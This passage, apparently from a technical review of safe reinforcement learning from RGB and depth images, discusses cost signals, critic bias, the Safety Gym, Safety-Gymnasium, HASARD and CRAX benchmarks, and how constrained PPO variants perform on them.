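In a CRAX navigation task, the robot receives a reward at every step for moving closer to its goal. The cost is zero except inside a hazard or on contact with an obstacle. If a policy incurs a cost of 1 on 25 steps of a 1,000-step episode, only 2.5% of the images it collects are paired with a nonzero cost. An encoder that learns from reward and cost therefore gets much more training signal about the appearance of goals than of hazards, and the imbalance grows as the policy becomes safer.

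The timing of the cost also makes constraints harder to satisfy from pixels. The robot incurs a cost when it enters one of Safety Gym's flat hazard discs, but by then much of the disc is under the robot and outside the picture. The useful images, taken earlier while the disc was still ahead, had an immediate cost of zero.

Tetteh and Fleming tried to get earlier warnings from CLIP, a pretrained network that scores how well a picture matches a sentence. One of their sentences described a race car about to crash into a barrier. On the hardest of three simulated driving settings, the share of episodes whose cost exceeded four times the budget fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. On the easiest it rose from 14.0% to 32.7%, and on the middle one there was no detectable change. In the car race, none of the CLIP scores rose in the 40 steps before a collision, which shows that ready-made image scores may not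 give early warnings. The study doesn't show how rare costs affect an image encoder, because its policies acted on state vectors and used CLIP only in training.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) compared two cost signals for training vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained policies that map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. In one version, the safety critic learned from a binary signal that marked each step as safe or as a collision. In the other, it learned from graded ratings that a separate model gave every frame for features such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. Success meant reaching the goal without any violation.

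| Simulated task | Success, two values | Success, graded | Cost, two values | Cost, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor navigation (TurtleBot) | 0.31 | 0.54 | 2.80 | 6.90 |
| Household navigation | 0.65 | 0.68 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| Household fetching | 0.60 | 0.49 | 7.14 | 5.50 |
| Reaching with a robot arm | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1.20 | 3.50 |

The two-value version has the lower cost in two of the four tasks, but also much lower success. Tayal and Nambi explain that a critic with no information away from the point of collision intervenes too early and keeps the policy from exploring safe actions. In those two tasks, the sparse signal seems to have made the robot too cautious rather than less safe.

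The graded ratings also contain the rating model's mistakes, so the test changed both the detail and the accuracy of the signal. Collisions were common enough in these simulations for the critic to learn from them, and Tayal and Nambi list very rare unsafe events as a limitation of their method.

### Errors in the safety critic

Each update of the Lagrange multiplier needs an estimate of the policy's cost. Earlier work with full state information estimated it by averaging the safety critic's predictions over stored experience. Hogewind and colleagues tried this with images and found that bias in the predictions was enough to prevent their agents from learning safe policies. Standard techniques for reducing such bias didn't solve the problem.

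Suppose the robot's true cost is 40 per episode, but the critic predicts 22. With a budget of 25 and a step size of 0.01, the multiplier should rise by 0.15, but it falls by 0.03. The penalty weakens while the robot is well over budget, and the same error can repeat at every update until the multiplier reaches zero. If the critic overestimates the cost, the multiplier keeps rising and the robot gives up reward unnecessarily.

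In Safe SLAC, Hogewind and colleagues updated the multiplier from the real cost of each training episode, so the critic's errors no longer control the strength of the penalty. Those errors still affect the policy, because the critic determines which actions it learns to avoid. The multiplier also remained sensitive to its step size. On a task with a four-legged robot, Safe SLAC ended slightly over its cost budget until they tripled the step size, which improved safety but reduced the reward.

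This is the most specific experimental finding about why training on images fails to produce safe policies, although the paper reports it without figures. The paper attributes the failure partly to the limited view and partly to the training method, which reuses old experience and updates the critic from its own predictions one step ahead. The test wasn't repeated with state vectors, so the contribution of the images themselves is still an inference. The finding also doesn't explain why PPO with a Lagrange multiplier violates constraints in CRAX, since that method normally uses measured episode costs already.

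### Longer training and more accidents

Learning from images usually takes more experience, because the agent has to learn to see as well as to act. Hogewind and colleagues point out that every step before the policy becomes safe can cause harm. Zhan and colleagues make the same argument about model-free methods, whose agents enter many hazards while exploring because they need many images to learn.

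A robot that spends 60 of every 1,000 training steps in hazards until it learns a safe policy will accumulate 60,000 unsafe steps if learning takes a million steps, and 180,000 if using images triples the training time. The final policy could be equally safe in both cases, so comparing only the final policies' safety would miss the 120,000 extra unsafe steps.

How much longer training takes depends heavily on the method. In the comparison by Zhan and colleagues, the image-based methods with a learned model ran for one million training steps on most tasks, and the model-free methods ran for ten million. Learning from images therefore doesn't always take more training steps in total. But Safe SLAC begins with 60,000 steps of random actions to collect data for its model, and on a physical robot those steps would need some other safeguard.

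CRAX doesn't measure the extra training that images require, because all its runs were the same length. Tomilin and colleagues measure constraint violations during training, but for policies trained on state vectors. For the small rolling robot, 500 million steps are about 46 days of continuous driving.

### Changes in colour, lighting and camera position

Dimming the lights or repainting an obstacle changes an image but not a state vector. A policy that satisfied its constraints in training may therefore violate them in a room that looks different, and the Lagrange multiplier can't correct this because it stops adjusting when training ends.

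Tayal and Nambi tested policies in simulation with obstacle colours and lighting not seen in training. They compared their method with SafeVLA, an earlier method that trains vision-language-action models with a Lagrange multiplier. In the TurtleBot task, new colours raised SafeVLA's average cost from 14.6 to 22.6, and new lighting raised it to 22.7. The success rate fell only from 0.34 to about 0.30, so looking at success alone would have missed most of the damage. In the household fetching task, new colours raised SafeVLA's cost from 8.98 to 15.1, while new lighting slightly lowered it.

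ShieldVLA had a lower cost than SafeVLA under every condition. With both changes, its cost rose from 6.9 to 10.7 in the TurtleBot task but fell from 1.44 to 0.77 in household navigation. Tayal and Nambi suggest that the drop occurs because an uncertain critic becomes more cautious and steers the policy towards recovery sooner. This is hard to reconcile with their design, which uses the critic only during training, so the result may well hold but needs another explanation.

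Their tests didn't include changes in camera position, which can be more disruptive. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several image-based methods on tasks with a simulated robotic hand. The performance of one method, PIE-G, fell only slightly further as changes in colour and background became more severe, but much further as the camera moved away from its original view. Two other methods also deteriorated sharply as the camera changes increased. These tests measure task performance and have no cost budget.

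Camera position could also matter for safety, because a small tilt changes how far away a hazard appears to be. From the camera 0.2 metres above the floor, a hazard 2 metres away appears 3.2 pixels below the horizon. If the camera tilts down by about 3.6 degrees, the hazard moves up by 2 pixels, to where a hazard more than 5 metres away appeared before the tilt. A policy that judges distance by this cue alone would then brake or turn too late, even though the hazard is visible.

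## Which benchmark tasks use RGB and depth images, and what do they measure?

Most of the evidence on learning safe policies from images comes from four sets of simulated tasks: Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium, HASARD and CRAX. They differ in what the camera shows, which events incur a cost and how large the cost budget is, so a policy that counts as safe in one may have met a much weaker requirement than a safe policy in another.

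### Safety Gym with the camera on

Image-based studies in Safety Gym usually use six tasks known as SG6. Each task's name gives the robot, the job and the difficulty level. In PointGoal1, CarGoal1 and DoggoGoal1, a small rolling robot, a two-wheeled car and a four-legged robot, respectively, travel to goals among hazards. PointGoal2 has more hazards and adds vases, which carry a cost if the robot touches or moves them. In PointButton1, the robot must touch the highlighted button while avoiding moving obstacles called gremlins. In PointPush1, the robot pushes a box that blocks its camera.

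LAMBDA and Safe SLAC both took 64 × 64 colour frames from a camera on the robot and kept the usual budget of 25.

SG6 varies the robot's body and task much more than the scenery. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) calls Safety Gym's visuals simplistic because they consist of basic geometric shapes. A good SG6 score shows that a policy can handle coloured discs and boxes on an open floor, but it is weak evidence that the policy can handle cluttered scenes.

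The table comparing eight benchmarks in Tomilin and colleagues' HASARD paper is not a reliable guide to the older ones. It wrongly lists Safety Gym as having no vision input. Safety Gym's code includes a camera, and Ji and colleagues credit it with "rudimentary visual input support". The table also lists Safety-Gymnasium as having no randomness, although its goals reappear at random positions and Ji and colleagues link the unstable results on its navigation tasks to high randomness.

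### Safety-Gymnasium's vision tasks

Safety Gym used its physics engine, MuJoCo, through a separate library that received no updates after 2021 and rendered images slowly on servers without a display. Safety-Gymnasium uses MuJoCo directly and, according to Ji and colleagues, renders twice as fast on a CPU. It also adds a suite of vision-only tasks with more realistic scenes, including Building, Race and FormulaOne. The robot still travels to a goal and avoids obstacles, and higher levels add more obstacles.

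The suite supports both RGB and RGB-D input. A simulator calculates depth from the scene geometry, so the depth channel is exact at every pixel unless someone adds noise. Real depth cameras return noisy values, and often none for glass or shiny surfaces. A policy that satisfies its safety constraints on simulated RGB-D has therefore had better depth data than it would get on a robot.

Ji and colleagues' analysis covers 54 environments, none of them from the vision suite, so their results don't show how hard the vision tasks are. The environments are 40 navigation tasks, six tasks with a speed limit, and eight versions of the speed-limit tasks in which several agents control parts of one body. The experiments used a budget of 25 and small policy networks suited to state vectors.

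### HASARD's six *Doom* tasks

HASARD runs on ViZDoom, a research version of *Doom*. The agent's view is 160 × 120 pixels with a 90-degree field of view, and a strip along the bottom shows its health, ammunition and other figures. An episode lasts 2,100 steps, or one minute at the game's normal speed, unless something ends it early.

Tomilin and colleagues shrank each frame to 128 × 72 pixels before passing it to the network. They also repeated each chosen action for four steps, so a full episode contained 525 decisions.

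**Remedy Rush** requires the agent to recognise objects. The agent earns 1, 3 or 6 points for different health items and incurs a cost of 1 for each harmful item it picks up. From the second level on, the lights go out at intervals. The agent can then stand still, rely on its memory of where things were, or look for night-vision goggles, which tint the whole image green.

In **Collateral Damage**, the agent stands in one place and fires rockets at fast-moving hostile units while neutral units wander nearby. Rockets take time to arrive and their blasts cover a wide area, so the agent has to predict where all the units will be when a rocket lands. The published formula adds 1 to the cost for each neutral unit that dies and nothing for one that is only wounded.

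In **Volcanic Venture**, the agent jumps between platforms to collect items and incurs a cost of 1 for every step it spends on lava. Lava covers 60% of the floor at the first level and 80% at the third, where the platforms also move up and down. The agent starts with 1,000 health and loses one point per step on lava, so the health figure at the bottom of the frame also shows how much cost it has incurred. The digits may be unreadable after the image is shrunk, but if the agent can read them, it has information that a robot's camera would not normally provide.

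**Precipice Plunge** tests depth perception. The agent earns reward for descending a cave and pays for the health it loses in falls:

$$c=\begin{cases}0.1\,(h-96) & \text{if } h>96\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *h* is the height of the fall in game units. The first level has a staircase with steps of 24 units, which cost nothing. At the third level the rows of pillars are 192 units apart on average, and a fall of that height costs 9.6. The agent has to look down to choose a landing place, but ViZDoom stretches the image when the camera tilts, so the view is least accurate when the agent needs it most.

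**Detonator's Dilemma** rewards the agent for shooting explosive barrels. One explosion can set off others, and neutral units walk among the barrels. The cost is 1 for each neutral unit killed plus 0.04 for each point of health the agent loses, so losing 25 points of health counts the same as killing one neutral unit.

**Armament Burden**, the sixth task, has the agent carry weapons to a delivery zone without exceeding a weight limit.

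HASARD doesn't give its default cost budgets as numbers. They are probably 50 in Armament Burden, Volcanic Venture and Precipice Plunge, and 5 in the other three tasks, because constrained policies that track their budget closely end near those costs. HASARD also has a strict version with a budget of zero, where touching lava ends the episode and an overloaded agent loses all its weapons.

### How Armament Burden gets harder

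Each episode of Armament Burden starts with ten random weapons scattered over the map. Heavier weapons earn more on delivery. If the total weight *w* exceeds the agent's capacity *C*, the cost at each step is

$$c_t=k_t\,\frac{w-C}{C}$$

where *k* is 1 on a step when the agent picks something up and 0.1 on any other step. An agent that takes a weapon and ends up 20% over capacity pays 0.2 at once and then 0.02 per step. If it walks around like this for 500 steps, the total is about 10, a fifth of the apparent budget. It also moves at only 80% of its normal speed, so the journey takes longer and costs more. It can drop everything it is carrying at any time.

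At the first level, the ground is almost flat and the whole map is visible, with the delivery zone in blue. The agent mainly has to work out which weapons are worth carrying given their weight.

The second level adds obstacles and uneven terrain that hide the weapons and the delivery zone. The agent has to explore, jump onto raised surfaces and remember the way back. Patterned walls and floors make the weapons harder to see.

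The third level keeps all of this and adds decoys and acid pits. A decoy weighs as much as a weapon but earns no reward. The agent receives a single reward for the whole load on delivery, so it is hard to learn which items contributed. The 20 pits appear in new places each episode, and falling into one takes all the agent's health and incurs a large cost. The agent can jump over the pits with a light load but may have to go around them with a heavy one.

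Each level adds several difficulties at once, so a lower score at the third level isn't necessarily due to poorer perception. The agent may have overlooked a pit, or it may have seen every pit and decoy clearly but not learned that decoys are worthless.

The published description also leaves the best strategy unclear because it gives two conflicting lists of weapon weights. In one table, each weapon's weight equals its reward, from 0.1 for a pistol to 1.0 for the largest gun, so every weapon earns the same reward per unit of weight. In the list given with the cost formula, the pistol weighs 0.05 and the largest gun 6.0. With those weights, a pistol earns twelve times as much reward per unit of weight as the largest gun, so ignoring heavy weapons would be sensible rather than overcautious. Anyone interpreting an agent's choices in this task should first check which weights the code uses.

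### CRAX's eight tasks and two cameras

CRAX covers a wider range of bodies than HASARD and simulates their physics in more detail. Tomilin and colleagues chose one robot for each of its eight tasks in their tests:

| Task | The robot's job | What costs | Change from level 1 to level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | Roll to goals | Entering or hitting hazards | From 12 hazards to 20, of which 8 are solid |
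| Point Push | Push a block to a goal | Entering or hitting hazards | The goal starts to move |
| Point Circle | Circle a fixed point | Leaving the permitted area | The area shrinks and two hazards appear |
| Humanoid Velocity | Walk forward | Exceeding a speed limit | Limit falls from 1.41 to 0.71 m/s |
| Humanoid Height | Move forward while crouching | Rising above a height limit | Limit falls from 1.30 to 1.00 m |
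| Spider Lift | Walk on six legs | Putting a banned foot on the floor | From two banned feet to four |
| Walker Pathway | Walk along a path on two legs | Stepping in hazards, or falling | Longest gap between hazards falls from 6 to 2 m |
| Reacher Reach | Reach a target with a jointed arm | Any part of the arm touching a hazard | From four hazards to ten |

These costs fall into five types, based on hazards, speed, height, foot contact and boundaries. The speed, boundary and foot contact costs are all-or-nothing. The foot contact cost, for example, applies whenever a banned foot touches the floor. Others are graded. Inside a round hazard in Point Goal, the cost is proportional to 1 − *D*/*r*, where *D* is the robot's distance from the centre and *r* is the hazard's radius. The cost is almost zero just inside the edge and half the maximum halfway to the centre. In Humanoid Height, the cost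 grows with the distance above the limit.

A camera on the robot may not show what some of these costs depend on, such as where the spider's feet are or how high the humanoid is standing.

CRAX's egocentric camera is mounted on the robot in every task, but its allocentric camera varies by task. It follows the robot from above at an angle in Point Goal, stays fixed over the arena in Point Circle, and moves alongside the walker in Walker Pathway. Researchers can also give the policy and the critics different inputs, for example by training a policy on images using a safety critic that receives exact state readings.

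### Rendering on the GPU

In most older benchmarks, the simulator runs on the CPU and the neural network runs on a graphics processor (GPU), so each image has to be copied from one to the other. CRAX's PPO runs use 2,048 copies of a task in parallel. If every copy produces a 64 × 64 colour frame, each simulated step produces about 25 megabytes of images. CRAX runs the physics, rendering and training in one compiled program on the GPU, so the images never leave the GPU.

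Tomilin and colleagues compared the speed of CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium on three tasks that both include. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with a few copies running, but it levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second and ran out of memory above 256 copies. CRAX peaked at about 340,000 steps per second with the humanoid and around a million on the other two tasks, which is 25 to 180 times Safety-Gymnasium's peak. They estimate that their full set of experiments took two weeks on one GPU and would have taken close to a year on Safety-Gymnasium.

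These figures are for state vectors, CRAX's default input. The paper gives no speed for images, so we can't assume that the abstract's claim of "up to 200x faster training" applies to vision. Training from pixels is presumably slower, by an unknown amount, because it requires drawing a frame for each of thousands of copies at every step.

In HASARD's speed test, which involves images, HASARD processed about 54,000 frames per second over two hours of training, and Safety-Gymnasium processed 180 on the same hardware. But Tomilin and colleagues ran Safety-Gymnasium through OmniSafe with default settings, and they attribute its low speed to a lack of effective parallelization. In the CRAX measurements, which used the same model of CPU, Safety-Gymnasium simulated at least sixteen times as many steps per second when many copies ran at once. Those measurements exclude training time, so the two tests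 aren't directly comparable, but much of the 300-fold gap probably comes from the training software rather than from *Doom* needing little computation.

### The benchmarks side by side

Two driving simulators, MetaDrive and CARLA, also provide camera images. They are general platforms, so each study largely chooses its own task, camera and cost function, which makes results harder to compare. Tomilin and colleagues class MetaDrive as light to run and CARLA as heavy.

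| Benchmark | Tasks | Camera and image | Cost events | Budget per episode | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (SG6) | Reaching goals, pressing buttons, pushing a box | On the robot; 64 × 64 RGB in LAMBDA and Safe SLAC | Entering hazards, hitting obstacles | 25 in 1,000 steps | Renders half as fast as Safety-Gymnasium |
| Safety-Gymnasium vision suite | Reaching goals in more detailed scenes | On the robot; RGB or RGB-D | Entering hazards, hitting obstacles | 25 in the paper's state-vector tests | At most 3,000–20,000 steps/s, with state vectors |
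| HASARD | Six *Doom* tasks | First-person; 160 × 120 RGB | Overloading, harmful items, lava, falls, harm to neutral units | About 50 or 5 in 2,100 steps | About 54,000 frames/s, with images |
| CRAX | Eight tasks in navigation, walking and reaching | On the robot or outside it; 64 × 64 RGB | Hazards, speed, height, foot contact, boundaries | 25 in 200 to 2,000 steps | 340,000 to 1 million steps/s, with state vectors |
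| MetaDrive and CARLA | Driving | Chosen by the user | Collisions and other driving errors, depending on the study | Depends on the study | MetaDrive light, CARLA heavy |

Scores in different rows aren't comparable, even when the tasks share a name. CRAX's Point Goal has more goals and denser hazards than the version in Safety-Gymnasium, and Tomilin and colleagues warn against comparing the two. They did closely match one task, in which a four-legged robot has to obey a speed limit. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier reached a reward of about 3,000 with a cost of around 25 in both benchmarks, but it took 1.0 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium.

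### Does flat ground make the task too easy?

In the HASARD paper, Tomilin and colleagues object that Safety-Gymnasium's vision tasks are effectively two-dimensional. The robots never move vertically, so every task amounts to reaching a target on a plane without hitting anything. They add that the hazards stand still or follow fixed routes.

The description is fair, but flat ground simplifies route planning more than vision. The image is still a projection of a three-dimensional scene, so the robot has to work out how far away an obstacle is and what lies behind it. Most wheeled robots also work on flat floors.

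The objection also applies to parts of HASARD. In Collateral Damage, the agent can't move and the hostile units run between set points. The first level of Armament Burden is nearly flat. In Detonator's Dilemma, each neutral unit heads for one of seven patrol points, chosen at random every five seconds, which Tomilin and colleagues say makes its movements more predictable.

HASARD's main advantage is that its tasks require an agent to get more kinds of information from the image. A Safety-Gymnasium robot can do well by steering away from everything except the goal. In HASARD, an agent has to approach some objects and avoid others in Remedy Rush, and anticipate movement in Collateral Damage.

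In exchange, HASARD lacks realistic control. In the standard experiments, the agent chooses from 6 to 54 combinations of key presses, depending on the task. The full set of 864 combinations plus two continuous aiming controls makes learning much harder. The game's simple physics also leaves out much of what makes a real vehicle hard to stop or turn in time. Tomilin and colleagues write that an agent that excels in HASARD would be nowhere near capable of driving a car. A high score is evidence that a method can learn to recognise and predict dangers from images under a budget. CRAX and Safety-Gymnasium are better tests of whether it can also control a body with momentum.

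Unlike CRAX, HASARD has no state-vector version for comparison, so a low score could reflect poor vision, memory or planning. Its extra depth and label channels only partly help to separate these causes.

### What a safe score means

CRAX uses a cost budget of 25 in every task, which is stricter when episodes are longer. An episode lasts 200 steps in Reacher Reach and 2,000 in Point Push. If each step touching a single hazard costs 1, the arm in Reacher Reach can touch one in up to one step in eight and still count as safe, while the rolling robot in Point Push is limited to one step in 80. Graded costs loosen the limit, because a robot that only clips the edges of hazards can spend far more than 25 steps inside them and stay within the budget.

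The cost budget has no effect at the first level of Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway. Unconstrained PPO, which ignores cost, still stays within the budget, with final average costs of 20.2 and 15.0. Passing these levels therefore doesn't show that a method can respect a constraint.

A pass-or-fail threshold can also exaggerate small differences. At the first level of Point Goal, with state vectors, FOCOPS had a reward of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1, while PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. Tomilin and colleagues count only the second as safe, so it wins the task. But the costs differ by less than 1% of the budget, which is smaller than the uncertainty across ten training runs. Uncertainty is larger with fewer runs. Averaged over CRAX's first-level tasks, the 95% confidence interval extended about 90% of the mean either way with two runs, 40% with three and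 22% with five, which is the number used for HASARD's results.

Constrained agents can earn more reward than unconstrained PPO, because PPO may learn a task badly. Papers still often treat PPO's reward as a ceiling, assuming that an agent that ignores safety should earn at least as much as one that doesn't. Ji and colleagues divide every reward by PPO's for this purpose, but on PointPush1, one constrained algorithm in their tests earned 5.3 times PPO's reward and stayed within the cost budget. In HASARD's easiest version of Armament Burden, a human player averaged a reward of 18.6 over ten episodes at a cost of 43, while PPO earned 9.7 at a cost of 109. A method that reaches 90% of PPO's reward in that task is therefore still far from the best safe performance.

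Rewards aren't comparable across difficulty levels either. Detonator's Dilemma has 10 barrels at its first level and 20 at its third, and PPO's reward rises from 30 to 50 between them, even though the third level is meant to be harder.

### Violations that the final average hides

HASARD's main results, like CRAX's, leave out the costs an agent incurs during training. Two robots that both finish training with an average cost of 24 would therefore have the same reported cost, even if one stayed at or below 25 from the start and the other averaged 275 for the first fifth of training before it learned to avoid hazards.

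In an appendix to the CRAX paper, Tomilin and colleagues propose a measure that tells the two apart:

$$V=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\left(C(t)-d,\ 0\right)dt$$

Here *C*(*t*) is the policy's average episode cost after *t* training steps, *d* is the budget, and training runs from *T*₀ to *T*₁. The result is the average overshoot as a fraction of the budget. The first robot scores 0. The second exceeds its budget by 250 for a fifth of training, which gives 0.2 × 250/25 = 2.

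The maximum in the formula prevents low-cost periods from offsetting high-cost ones. An agent whose cost alternates between 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one whose cost stays at 25, but it scores 0.5 instead of 0. Because the formula uses average costs, the score may still not show a single disastrous episode.

Tomilin and colleagues applied it to four constrained methods at the first level of each task. In Humanoid Velocity, all four finished within budget, but three had exceeded it during training. P3O exceeded it the most, by more than the full budget per episode on average. Training lasted 500 million steps, or 250,000 episodes of 2,000 steps each, so P3O accumulated more than six million units of cost above the budget. P3O also learned fastest overall, and a comparison of final policies would include its reward but not its violations during training.

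Ji and colleagues sorted the costs recorded during training into bands, from strongly safe to strongly unsafe. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier had a larger share of its costs in both extreme bands than constrained policy optimisation, whose costs stayed closer to the limit. Adding the control terms from Stooke and colleagues reduced the share in the strongly unsafe band.

In CRAX, Point Push and Point Circle were the only tasks in which every method noticeably exceeded the budget during training. Tomilin and colleagues explain that an agent has to discover which behaviour is unsafe before it can avoid it. The same is true of Point Goal, where the violations were smaller, so something else about pushing and circling must also matter. In Point Circle, the reward could be a factor, since the unconstrained agent gets the most reward by orbiting outside the permitted area for the whole episode.

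## How well do standard constrained algorithms do from pixels?

Most of the constrained methods tested on images were designed for state vectors. Researchers adapt them to camera input by replacing the network that reads the input and keeping everything else, including the rule that turns a measured cost into a policy update. HASARD tests PPO and five constrained variants of it this way. CRAX's image experiments include another constrained method, FOCOPS.

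### How each method handles the cost

After each batch of experience, PPO estimates the advantage *A* of every action in it, which is how much better the action turned out than the critic predicted. It then makes good actions more likely and bad ones less likely by maximising

$$L(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right)\right]$$

where *ρ* is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The clip removes the incentive to change the policy too far on the evidence of a single batch. With *ε* = 0.3, an action that the old policy chose 20% of the time gains nothing from rising above 26%.

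PPOCost is PPO with a fixed multiple of the cost subtracted from the reward. If the multiple is 1, as in CRAX, the agent's caution depends on the units the benchmark uses for reward and cost. In Remedy Rush, each harmful item adds 1 to the cost, so picking one up on the way to a 3-point health item is a net gain, however many harmful items the agent has already collected.

PPOLag uses the Lagrange multiplier as the weight on cost, so the weight rises while the policy is over budget. PPOPID computes the same multiplier from three terms:

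$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\ K_P\,\Delta+K_I\sum\Delta+K_D\max(0,\ C-C_{\text{prev}})\right),\qquad \Delta=C-d$$

Here *C* is the latest average episode cost, *C*<sub>prev</sub> is the one before it and *d* is the budget. The sum is the plain multiplier, which climbed to 0.80 and stayed there in the earlier example, where costs fell through 40, 35, 30 and 25. Adding the first term with *K<sub>P</sub>* = 0.02 gives 0.95, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, so the penalty is stronger at the start and is already falling when the cost reaches the budget. The third term acts only when the cost is rising.

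PPOSauté leaves the penalty weight alone and changes what the agent observes. It adds a number *z* for the remaining budget, which starts at 1 and follows

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t/d}{\gamma}$$

With *γ* = 1 and a budget of 5, three harmful items would leave *z* at 0.4. Once *z* reaches zero, the agent gets a fixed penalty at every step instead of its reward. Further violations don't increase the penalty, so the agent has no reason to avoid them for the rest of the episode.

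The discount factor *γ* is usually slightly below 1, which lets a partly spent budget recover. At 0.95, a half-spent budget is full again after 14 steps without cost, while at 0.999 this takes almost 700. This difference probably explains why Tomilin and colleagues found PPOSauté the most sensitive method in CRAX's state-vector tests. At 0.95, its costs were between 84 and 102 on three tasks, against a budget of 25. At 0.999, it met the budget on all three, but its return was negative on two.

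P3O, short for penalised proximal policy optimisation, applies a penalty only if it expects the policy to be over budget after the update. Leaving out scaling factors, it solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ L_r(\pi)-\kappa\max\left(0,\ C-d+L_c(\pi)\right)$$

where *L<sub>r</sub>* and *L<sub>c</sub>* are clipped estimates of how the update changes reward and cost. In CRAX, the coefficient *κ* starts at 0.01, grows by 10% when the policy violates the constraint, shrinks by 10% when it doesn't, and can't exceed 50. Getting from the starting value to the maximum takes about 90 increases in a row, so the agent spends its early training with almost no penalty.

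FOCOPS, or first-order constrained optimisation in policy space, works in two stages. It first calculates what the improved policy should be for the observations in the batch, without asking whether the network can represent it:

$$\pi^*(a\mid o)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid o)\,\exp\left(\frac{A_r-\lambda A_c}{\tau}\right)$$

*A<sub>r</sub>* and *A<sub>c</sub>* are the action's advantages in reward and in cost, *λ* is again a multiplier that responds to the budget, and *τ* controls how far the new policy may move from the old one. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its probabilities close to these targets. Suppose the wheeled robot is equally likely to cross a hazard or go round it. Crossing has a reward advantage of 1 and a cost advantage of 2, and going round has zero for both. If *λ* is 1 and *τ* is 1.5, the target probability of crossing is 34%.

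### Remedy Rush as a worked case

HASARD trained each of its six methods for 500 million steps on every task at every level, with five random seeds. The results average the last ten measurements of each run. It also tested different budgets, using 25, 50 and 75 in three tasks and 2.5, 5 and 7.5 in the others, which is consistent with default budgets of 50 and 5.

At the first level of Remedy Rush, the results were:

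| Method | Reward | Cost (budget 5) | Share of PPO's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.78 | 52.44 | 100% |
| PPOCost | 28.21 | 6.75 | 56% |
| PPOLag | 36.37 | 5.25 | 72% |
| PPOSauté | 20.50 | 9.18 | 40% |
| PPOPID | 38.19 | 4.90 | 75% |
| P3O | 37.90 | 4.78 | 75% |

On the easiest level, PPO picked up about 52 harmful items per episode. PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O cut that by roughly 90% and kept almost three quarters of PPO's reward. The agents had to tell the items apart by appearance, so their perception was good enough for this level. PPOCost and PPOSauté did worse than those three on both reward and cost.

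Maps of the PPOPID agent's movements over 100 million training steps show that it first wandered at random and ran into walls, then learned a risky route with high reward and high cost. It next restricted its movements to get under the cost budget, then extended them again while keeping the cost low. HASARD's project site describes a PPOPID agent that, in one task, stopped moving altogether before it found a better policy. The final cost of 4.90 does not include violations from the risky phase.

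### Does PPOPID consistently meet the budget?

HASARD's designers write that PPOPID consistently meets the constraints. Read strictly, their own figures contradict this. Its average cost was above budget in nine of the 18 combinations of task and level. But the excess was never more than 5%, and in most of the nine it was under 3%. Counting all six methods in the same way gives:

| Method | Within budget | At most 10% over | Highest cost as a multiple of the budget |
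|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 of 18 | 0 of 18 | 17.9 |
| PPOCost | 11 | 11 | 4.8 |
| PPOLag | 3 | 13 | 1.9 |
| PPOSauté | 7 | 7 | 8.5 |
| PPOPID | 9 | 18 | 1.05 |
| P3O | 10 | 11 | 8.6 |

Under a strict count, PPOCost meets the constraints most often, partly because some of its agents did almost nothing, earning a reward of 0.01 at the second and third levels of Remedy Rush. With a 10% margin, PPOPID is far ahead. In 14 of the 18 cases, it also has the highest reward of the methods that pass, compared with eight cases under the strict rule.

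The margin seems fairer to the Lagrangian methods. Their multiplier stops changing when the average cost equals the budget, so the policy should end up close to the limit, either slightly above or slightly below it. PPOPID's results fit this pattern. PPOLag exceeded the budget in 15 of 18 cases, which is harder to attribute to chance, and its cost at the third level of Remedy Rush was 9.74, nearly twice the limit. If a system must stay below 5, its designer could train with a budget of 4.5 and accept slightly less reward.

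Counting safe results understates how clearly PPOPID beat PPOLag. PPOPID earned more reward in all 18 cases and had a lower cost in 16.

P3O did worst in Precipice Plunge, where the agent climbs or falls down a cave. Its costs there were 176, 179 and 429 at the three levels, against a budget of 50. Rewards in this task run into the hundreds, far higher than in the other five, so the penalty may not have grown enough to outweigh them. P3O also exceeded the budget at every level of Detonator's Dilemma, by 32% to 50%.

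PPOCost, which subtracts the cost from the reward, did surprisingly well in two cases. At the first level of Precipice Plunge, it earned 98% of PPO's reward with a cost of 0.69. PPOPID earned slightly less and ended with a cost of 43.91, because its rule does not discourage costs below the budget. At the second level of Armament Burden, PPOCost earned 7.59 with a cost of 6.20, while PPO earned 4.24 with a cost of 99.59. In both tasks, the agent can be cautious without losing much reward. The first level of Precipice Plunge has a staircase that causes no fall damage, and an overloaded agent in Armament Burden walks more slowly, so it also delivers less.

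The best methods still perform much worse than a skilled person. HASARD reports that an expert human player outperforms all of them at the first level. On Armament Burden, PPOPID earned less than half the human's reward at a similar safety cost.

### Tighter and looser budgets

HASARD retrained PPOLag at the first level of each task with cost limits of 0.5 and 1.5 times the default. The agent's cost followed the new limit each time, and a tighter limit lowered the reward. In some tasks, the change in reward was out of proportion to the change in the limit.

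Tomilin and colleagues ran a similar test in CRAX with state vectors and budgets of 15, 25 and 35. PPOLag again adapted to each limit, but lowering the budget by 10 reduced reward far more than raising it by 10 increased it. A plausible reason is that an agent first gives up the violations that earn it the least reward, so each further cut to the budget loses more reward.

PPOLag also met its budgets in HASARD with the full set of *Doom* controls instead of the simplified one. According to HASARD, it earned less reward that way, even though the full controls allow more efficient play. In these tests, the agents had more trouble earning reward than staying within the limit.

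### Harder levels and training in stages

The reward gap between safe and unconstrained agents widens at the higher levels. In Remedy Rush, PPO earned 50.78 at the first level and 53.16 at the third, while PPOPID's reward fell from 38.19 to 13.51, or from about 75% of PPO's reward to about 25%. In Precipice Plunge, PPOPID's reward fell from 95% of PPO's to 11%.

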